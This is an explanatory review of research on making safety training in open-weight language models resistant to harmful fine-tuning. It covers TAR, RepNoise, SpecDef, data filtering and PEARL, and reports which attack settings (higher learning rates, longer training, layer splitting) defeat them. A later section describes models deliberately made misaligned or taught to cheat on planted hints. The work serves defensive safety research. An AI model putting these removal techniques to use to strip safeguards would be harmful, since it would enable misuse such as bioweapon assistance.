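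The case that Llama 2's safety training was shallow therefore rests on the D(k) curves, the supplied openings and the fine-tuning that protected the first five tokens. That case would be nearly as strong if nobody had ever removed the model's refusals. For later models, the only comparable evidence comes from supplied openings, and the results vary widely between developers. A fairer test of the link between depth and durability would train one base model to refuse and, with the same amount of data, to do something unrelated that also begins with a stock phrase. If refusal took at least as many examples to remove as the unrelated behaviour, its fragility would be a general property of fine-tuned behaviour rather than a weakness specific to safety training.

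## Training methods meant to make safety harder to remove

Ordinary safety training does not prepare a model for an attacker who can change its weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods meant to do so, according to Hossain and colleagues. If a developer adopted one that worked, safety training could be much harder to remove from its next generation of models. So far, most of the methods that other researchers have tested only delay the removal, and the developers of the most popular open-weight models of 2025 did not report using any of the proposed methods.

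In an open-weight model, a defence has to do all its work before release, because the attacker controls everything after that.

### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated attacks. An inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. An outer loop checks how well the safeguards survived in the copy, then adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack will be less effective.

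In simplified notation, Zloczower and colleagues give the objective of this kind of training as

A(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, and θ′ is the weights of the attacked copy. A is low when the released model is safe and useful, R is low when the copy has resisted the attack, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each adjustment to θ requires a whole simulated attack, so in practice the simulated attacks must be short, whereas a real attacker can train for longer.

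Booster, a cheaper method, simulates a single harmful step. It penalises the amount by which that step lowers the loss on harmful answers:

H(θ) − H(θ′).

If the step lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the same step lower the loss by much less, perhaps from 3.0 to 2.9.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric argument to reach nearly the same penalty as Booster. The penalty is meant to keep the harmful loss flat around the released weights, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. When the penalty's strength is fixed, the training rule becomes the same as Booster's. The full method also gives less weight to suspicious examples during fine-tuning, which only a company that controls the fine-tuning can do.

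Some defences don't simulate an attack. Vaccine, for example, trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations in the most damaging way it can find within a set limit. The idea is that a model that can refuse under these disturbances should also refuse after moderate fine-tuning.

### Scrambling harmful representations

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so when a chat model reads part of a harmful answer, its activations still contain much of the information needed to continue that answer. RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to destroy this information by training the model so that its activations on harmful answers resemble random noise. Other terms in the training objective keep the loss on harmful answers high and preserve ordinary behaviour. An attacker would then have to rebuild the lost information instead of just training the model to stop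 refusing.

This method comes closer to removing knowledge than TAR does, but it happens after pretraining, when the knowledge is already spread through the network. If the noise covers only the forms of harmful text used in the defence, fine-tuning may restore access to the same knowledge in another way.

### Making the attack break the model

A developer could instead let harmful training succeed but make it ruin the model. This approach takes its name from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Zloczower and colleagues, however, group that paper's method with TAR because the method tries to keep the model from learning the harmful task.

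Later methods aim to make a model lose its general abilities when it is fine-tuned on harmful data. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for general ability point in opposing directions. Each step of harmful fine-tuning then makes the model worse at general tasks. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary messages with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

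An attacker could try to counter SDD and CTRAP by adding ordinary examples to the harmful ones, which might repair the model's general ability during the attack. Zloczower and colleagues attacked both defenses with harmful examples only, so their results don't show whether either defense would work against a mixture.

### Slowing the attack

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance as a question of speed: how many steps does harmful fine-tuning need to reach a low loss? The answer depends partly on the curvature of the loss, L, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the attacker must take smaller steps and more of them. For the fastest standard method on a well-behaved loss, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the minimum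 is roughly

k = √(2Ld²/ε),

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Raising L a hundredfold therefore means about ten times as many steps.

Their own defence, SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing the model's output. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Changing the weights to 1,000 and 0.001 gives the same output, but adding 0.001 to the second weight now doubles it, which before would have taken a change of 1. Training steps of normal size therefore break the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to teach it much.

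SpecDef rescales a few weight matrices and adds layers that compensate for the rescaling. On gpt-oss-20b, this took under 15 seconds. General benchmark scores changed by no more than one point. When the researchers rescaled Llama 3.1 8B strongly enough, harmful fine-tuning broke the model within ten steps, and it gave almost no harmful answers.

Weaker rescaling could speed up the attack. At the lowest learning rate tested, the attack on the unprotected gpt-oss-20b took 580 steps to reach its target score. With a rescaling factor of 1,000, it took 16 steps, although at least one of the attacked models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A factor of 10,000 made every run break down.

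SpecDef blocks both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback because many people choose open-weight models to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss, as *Antibody* does, would stop a determined attacker, because a flatter loss allows larger training steps.

### Retesting TAR and RepNoise

TAR's developers reported that its safeguards lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and RepNoise's developers reported that harmful behaviour was hard to recover. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined both defences. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions did not hold when the attacks were repeated with different random seeds, training software, learning-rate schedules, prompt formats or data.

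These are ordinary variations rather than clever new attacks, which makes the result more damaging. A random seed, for example, may only change the order of the examples. An attacker can also keep trying. A defence that holds in 90% of independent runs will fail at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The average result over several runs is therefore much less informative about security than the worst one.

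Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier methods and found that their results also depended on settings. Four of the researchers had worked on RepNoise, so they had no obvious interest in making it look weak. In this test, the defences suppressed knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the attack was meant to restore it. The table gives the average number of training steps before three versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the weights.

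| Version | Score before attack | Lowest learning rate | Second lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the score rose by less than two points after 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have made TAR look very strong. At the highest rate, the defence failed after 66 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model. Part of this delay arose because the defended model started with a lower score, which therefore had to rise further. The delay is a small obstacle to an attacker because each step takes only seconds.

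The results for knowledge don't necessarily apply to refusals, but Rosati and colleagues report that when they varied the learning rate, TAR and RepNoise also failed against harmful fine-tuning.

### Defended models in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each from the researchers who developed its defence. The defences were TAR; ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusal directions during training; LAT, which trains against disturbed activations; and circuit breakers and CRL, which both disrupt harmful representations.

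Only TAR and CRL helped, and only slightly. TAR's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Some of the apparent gain in safety could therefore be a loss of ability.

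CRL kept the model's general ability. It reduced the average harmfulness score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may be useful against accidental damage. After malicious attacks, the average score was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune each changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the Llama chat model and Qwen3. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models.

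Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of random guessing. But they added very little safety, as average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or above.

The recommended settings might have been unfair to the defences, because some were designed for weaker attacks. To check this, the researchers searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, using an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They then searched again for the best attack on each defended model.

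The tuned defences helped against this weak attack. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 only from 0.56 to 0.41. The TAR version lowered the Llama chat model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every combination still scored at least 0.82.

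Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is large enough to matter to a company whose customers might accidentally include a little harmful data in their fine-tuning data. It is much less useful to the developer of an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune the model on as much harmful data as they like.

### Why longer training wears defences down

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. They sorted fifteen defences by training objective and found that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect against small changes to the weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack. RepNoise removes only the harmful representations that exist when the developer applies it, and SEAM and SDD depend on harmful learning also damaging the model.

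Developers cannot enforce these defences after releasing a model. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights, and enough steps may move them out of the region where the defence works. The developer could train against longer attacks, but the attacker has access to the finished model and can train for even longer.

This argument is informal and doesn't establish how many steps are enough. A defence would still be valuable if it held until the attack required nearly as many resources as training a new model.

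The researchers tested the idea by applying six of the fifteen defences to four models and attacking each combination at three learning rates. The six did not include TAR or RepNoise. Harmfulness rose in every run, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale, though the smallest increase was only 0.02.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the defences made almost no difference at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Vaccine did somewhat better on Llama 2, but the harmfulness score still rose from 0.01 to 0.39. General ability also rose during that attack, from 45% to 54%.

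VAA, which trains for the worst case within a range of weight changes, was the main exception. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.07 at any learning rate, but the defended model scored only 43% on general ability before the attack, compared with 66% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B, VAA also limited final harmfulness to 0.24, while general ability fell from 46% to 26%. Low general ability protects against misuse in a sense, since the attacker ends up with a poor model, but on Zephyr legitimate users would have had a poor model from the start.

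CTRAP was supposed to make the model collapse under attack. At the highest learning rate on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, but general ability fell only from 57% to 50%, a loss much too small to make the attack pointless.

Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the defences mean little. The Llama 3.1 results are more convincing because six quite different methods all scored within about 0.01 of the model with no defence.

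### A limit on slowing the attacker

Rosati and colleagues prove a limit for methods that slow fine-tuning through curvature. They first show that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, a developer can make the curvature arbitrarily high only by changing the largest singular value of the weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch an input.

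Their second result says that an attacker can reverse such a change by making the model larger. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n layers. By replacing each layer with k layers that do the same job together, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k),

at a cost of at most (k − 1)n extra layers. If the developer has raised M to 1,000,000, splitting each layer into three reduces it to 100. If the developer then raises M to 100,000,000, splitting each layer into four again gives 100. So a hundredfold increase by the developer costs the attacker only one more layer for each original one.

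The experiments broadly matched the theory. With one protected layer in Llama 3.1 8B and a rescaling factor of a billion, adding one or two layers did not help the attacker, but adding three let the model relearn the suppressed material in 30 steps.

Protecting every layer increased the compute needed for the attack. For a small, 360-million-parameter model, the attacker needed a version with four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the rescaling factor. In the most compute-intensive case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra compute might deter a hobbyist but would be only a minor obstacle for a well-funded group.

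The theorems are narrower than the paper's broadest statements suggest. Rosati and colleagues cite earlier work, rather than offering a proof, to rule out other ways to slow training, such as increasing the distance the weights must move. They argue that this distance is normally small because a pretrained model has already learned most of what a new task requires. A model that never learned the dangerous material could be an exception.

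### A positive result on planted misbehaviour

The most encouraging recent experiment is by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026). In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, they deliberately induced bad behaviour in gpt-oss-20b by fine-tuning it on insecure code. As in earlier research, the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to someone who was bored. They tried several ways of suppressing this behaviour and tested whether it returned after more training on insecure code.

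Their method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours the better ones. For some of these answers, the model has to continue from partway through a harmful reply that the misbehaving version wrote earlier, which trains it to recover. This idea comes from research on shallow safety alignment, but PEARL rewards the model's own attempts instead of having it copy written recoveries.

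Before suppression, 29.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Training on written safe answers cut this to 3.8%, but the rate rose to 14.8% after the model was trained on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate started at 1.0% and stayed below 2%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it rose from 3.2% to 6.3%.

A second experiment gave weaker results. The researchers taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, suppressed the cheating, and then retrained the models on 2,000 examples, most of which showed cheating. The exploit rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly without the hint but with the planted wrong answer when given the hint. After retraining, gpt-oss-20b's exploit rate was 21.8% when the cheating had been suppressed with PEARL and 35.5% when it had been suppressed with written examples of honest answers.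 Written recoveries did no better, at 35.4%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of written examples lasted longer than that of PEARL.

PEARL also held up well under training on harmless data. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples, gpt-oss-20b's exploit rate rose from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL, while the rate for the model trained on written examples rose from 5.9% to 11.1%.

Removing refusals is probably more like the cheating experiment than the insecure-code one, because someone who wants a model to explain how to make a weapon can train it directly on such answers. Training on insecure code encourages harmful answers only indirectly. When the retraining directly taught the unwanted behaviour, PEARL slowed its return but did not prevent it. He and colleagues present PEARL as a way to remove a fault the developer has found, and do not claim that it stops attackers. PEARL would be worth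 testing on refusals, with harmful fine-tuning and a range of attack settings.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, so that a model would lack the knowledge even if it stopped refusing. They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, whereas the best defences added after pretraining have withstood several hundred steps in outside tests.

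Rosati and colleagues' test was less favourable. One of the filtered models scored 40.8% on WMDP-Bio before the attack. At the highest learning rate, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 with TAR but far fewer than 10,000. At the next-highest rate, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Differences in training material and in how the two groups measured recovery could explain much of the gap, so the 10,000-step figure is not a general guarantee.

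Filtering has other limits, several of which Casper and colleagues describe. A model that doesn't know about a biological threat can still answer questions about it if someone supplies a textbook or scientific paper. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering out knowledge of hacking seems harder, since defending computers requires the same knowledge.

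Filtering also doesn't seem to make refusals more durable. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing research that it works better for whole areas of science than for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. A filtered model might lose its refusals as easily as any other and still be less dangerous, because it could give an attacker less information about the missing subject. The experiments that score only refusals or general willingness to comply would not detect that improvement.

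### What developers have adopted

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one model or family per developer. The models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5. None of the documentation mentioned training to resist tampering. For six of the ten, it mentioned choosing training data for safety, but in some cases this meant data for later stages of training, not filtered pretraining data.

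The researchers point out that a developer may use a method without reporting it. But a company that had made its models' refusals much harder to remove would have a good reason to say so.

Only gpt-oss came with a published test of adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. They meant to estimate what an attacker could do with the model after fine-tuning it, and did not claim that its refusals would survive. According to Casper and colleagues, the study also found that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective, which makes it harder to assume that the success of *Deep Ignorance* will carry over to larger commercial models.

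The lack of adoption is not very surprising given the test results. Several defences damage the model, SpecDef prevents useful fine-tuning, and an attacker can often overcome the rest by changing the learning rate or training for longer. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. A developer has to fund the defence and accept any loss of quality, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

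The survey ended in October 2025, so it doesn't cover later releases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. The 2026 studies of defences don't help with those releases, because they tested methods from research papers rather than defences that a major developer had built into a release. Ministral 3, released in December 2025, offers some indirect evidence. After Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of it on a single harmful request, all four fulfilled most other harmful requests, so any protection against fine-tuning that its developer had added did very little.
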